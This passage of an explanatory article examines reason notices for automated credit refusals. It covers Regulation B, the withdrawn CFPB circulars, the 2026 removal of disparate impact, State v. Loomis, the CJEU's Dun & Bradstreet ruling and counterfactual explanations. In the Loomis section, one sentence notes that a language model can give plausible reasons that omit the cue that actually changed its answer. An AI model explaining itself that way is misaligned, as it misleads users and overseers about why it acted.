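| Income | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 25 | 42 |
| Credit history | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | 130 |

An applicant is 15 points short on income and 5 points short on length of employment compared with people who barely passed, so income is the main reason. If she is compared with all applicants instead, the gaps are 18 and 22 points, and length of employment becomes the main reason. The gap in length of employment is smaller in the first comparison because most people near the pass mark have also been in their jobs for only a short time.

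This lender could avoid the problem by listing both factors. But according to the interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. With a dozen or more factors, the two methods could produce different lists of four. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

Both methods list only factors that the system scores. For a system that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives each factor's interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed. Ranking correlated factors that the system uses remains difficult.

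The ranking also depends on how the lender divides its form into entries. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short on card debt and 8 points short on each of three correlated entries: time in her job, time in her occupation and time since she was last unemployed. Card debt is the largest single shortfall, although her work history shortfall totals 24 points. If the lender merged the three entries into one and kept the same points, every decision would stay the same, but work history would become the main reason. Regulation B has no rule for when to group correlated factors.

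### The withdrawn circulars

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of two CFPB policy statements on machine learning, took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusals. A note added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. A surrogate's high fidelity on past applications would probably not meet that standard, since the home-ownership rule also has high fidelity.

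The second statement, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), addresses lenders that name a correlate of the real criterion. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by citing "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that profession mattered because of its connection to future income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in a summary that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

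The withdrawal changes the duty itself less than it might seem to. The circulars were policy statements that created no obligations of their own. They relied on the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, which still require accurate reasons. Under Regulation B's comments on its sample refusal forms, ticking the closest reason on the list is still not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. An applicant refused because of her profession would still have a good argument against a letter that cited income, but she would have to base it on the general wording, without the regulator's own example.

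### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A truthful letter can name a neutral factor that excludes far more members of one group than another. For decades, federal credit rules allowed challenges to such a factor based on its effects, a theory called disparate impact. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal agencies warned that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes and so produce discriminatory outcomes.

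Federal policy has since reversed. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that on April 22, 2026, the agency deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

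The changes that the CFPB lists limit what an applicant can do with a reason, though lenders must still give one. Under the effects test, she could challenge a neutral factor without knowing why the lender had chosen it. The new federal rule prohibits a neutral factor only if the lender chose it in order to discriminate, and neither the letter nor the model's formula shows the lender's purpose. A separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so outsiders will have fewer records for comparing stated reasons across lenders.

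*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the rule on October 29, 2026. This was the second suit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

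In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also argue that examining a policy's effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. For example, if a lender chose steady income as a criterion in order to exclude renters, its formula and its letters would both look neutral. The guidance creates no new rights, so applicants have to rely on existing state and federal law.

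### A sentence and a secret score

Defendants scored by COMPAS may lack the right that credit applicants have to be told the reasons for a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS scores. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the software weighted his answers.

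The court rejected the argument, reasoning that Loomis had received the report containing his scores and could check the information about him, much of which came from public records. But checking the inputs does not reveal the criterion, as the prisoner Glenn Rodríguez learned after finding an error on his COMPAS form.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, and the court could not settle the question because the method was secret. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

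The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to state other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports that contain the scores to warn judges that the company keeps secret how it weights the factors. These limits are useful, but they do not let anyone check how much a score affected a particular sentence. A judge who has seen a high score can sincerely list other grounds for a sentence that would have been shorter without the score, much as a language model can give plausible reasons that omit the cue that changed its answer.

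### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

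In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what information people must be given about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand.

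The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and the complexity of the process does not excuse the company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the result it had sent her. Like Regulation B, the ruling requires disclosure of the criterion actually used, so citing a variable that merely correlates with the result would not satisfy it. But the ruling has no equivalent of the American "principal reasons" requirement, and it leaves open how to rank several correlated inputs that the model did use.

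The Court of Justice held that a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation because most people could not understand it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account, but the Court of Justice did not adopt that list of requirements. Where the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK may never see the formula herself, but a regulator or court can examine it, an independent check that Loomis did not have.

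Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will extend the right to explanation to many decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers most uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The organization that uses the system will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected, unless other EU law already gives that person the same right. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so applicants probably cannot rely on the article before then.

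### Changing one input while the others stay the same

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much her result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, as is telling a refused borrower what income would have secured the loan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, examines the assumptions behind such explanations. Its central example is a lender that considers income and length of employment.

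To put numbers on it, suppose the lender's score is

income in thousands of dollars + 8 × years in current job,

and the pass mark is 64. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 40 + 16 = 56. The lender can truthfully write that she would have been approved with $8,000 more income.

| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
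| Nothing | $40,000 | 2 | 56 | Refused |
| Moves to a better-paid job | $50,000 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| Waits six months and gets a small raise | $44,000 | 2.5 | 64 | Approved |

If she changes jobs to earn more, her score falls even though her income rises by more than the letter specified. If she stays, half the specified raise is enough. The specified raise was based on the assumption that her income could change while her length of employment stayed the same, and the letter included no warning that changing jobs would count against her. She might not know that the lender considers length of employment.

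The same assumption makes the statement informative about the formula, but Wachter and colleagues also suggest calculating the effect of changing income and career together, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation. That may give better advice, but it can make the criterion harder to identify. "Had you had a steady income and owned a home, you would have been approved" is true of everyone refused by the lender who uses only income, and it wrongly suggests that owning a home would have helped. An explanation intended to identify the criterion should therefore change as few entries as possible, while advice on what to do next should account for everything the person's action would change.

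Even when a counterfactual changes only one entry, the lender must choose which one. The applicant could also have passed with one more year in her job, and whether that is a smaller change than $8,000 depends on how the lender compares dollars with years. If the lender treats one year as equivalent to $5,000, the extra year is the smaller change, but if it treats one year as equivalent to $10,000, the extra income is. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that lenders usually set such scales from the spread of values in their data, which has little to do with how hard either change is for a particular applicant.

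Principal reasons identify where an applicant did worst compared with other people, while counterfactuals often describe the easiest way for her to pass. A counterfactual that mentions only things she can change could hide that the decision depended largely on race. Principal reasons are better for exposing that, but they may give her no practical advice. If a model favors people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, she cannot tell from a letter citing "length of employment" whether she has been in her job too long or not long enough.

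Choosing the explanation gives the lender some power. For example, it could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning what would get her a cheaper one. An interactive tool that let her query the model with different entries would reduce this power. But with enough queries she might be able to reconstruct the model, so companies that want to keep their models secret have a reason to limit such tools.

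### How notices can still help

These problems are good reasons not to treat a refusal letter as a full account of the decision or a plan for getting approved, but weaker reasons to abandon the letters. Congress and the courts expected the duty to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know in advance that they had to explain their decisions. A letter can also help an applicant find a mistake without describing the whole formula, as long as it names the factor that contains the mistake.

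Suppose the applicant who scored 90 had been in her job much longer than the lender's file showed, and the correct entry is worth 35 points instead of 20. Her score would rise to 105 and she would pass. She could find the error from a letter that cited length of employment, but not from the letter the other accepted method would have produced, which cited only income. Listing every substantial shortfall, up to the customary four, would therefore help more people than naming only the largest.

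There is less evidence about how people respond to these letters. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan call for studies that follow applicants over time and record which changes led to approval. They also recommend that the law require lenders to disclose how they chose the reasons. In the scoring example, the applicant would then know whether the lender had compared her with everyone who applied or only with people who barely passed.
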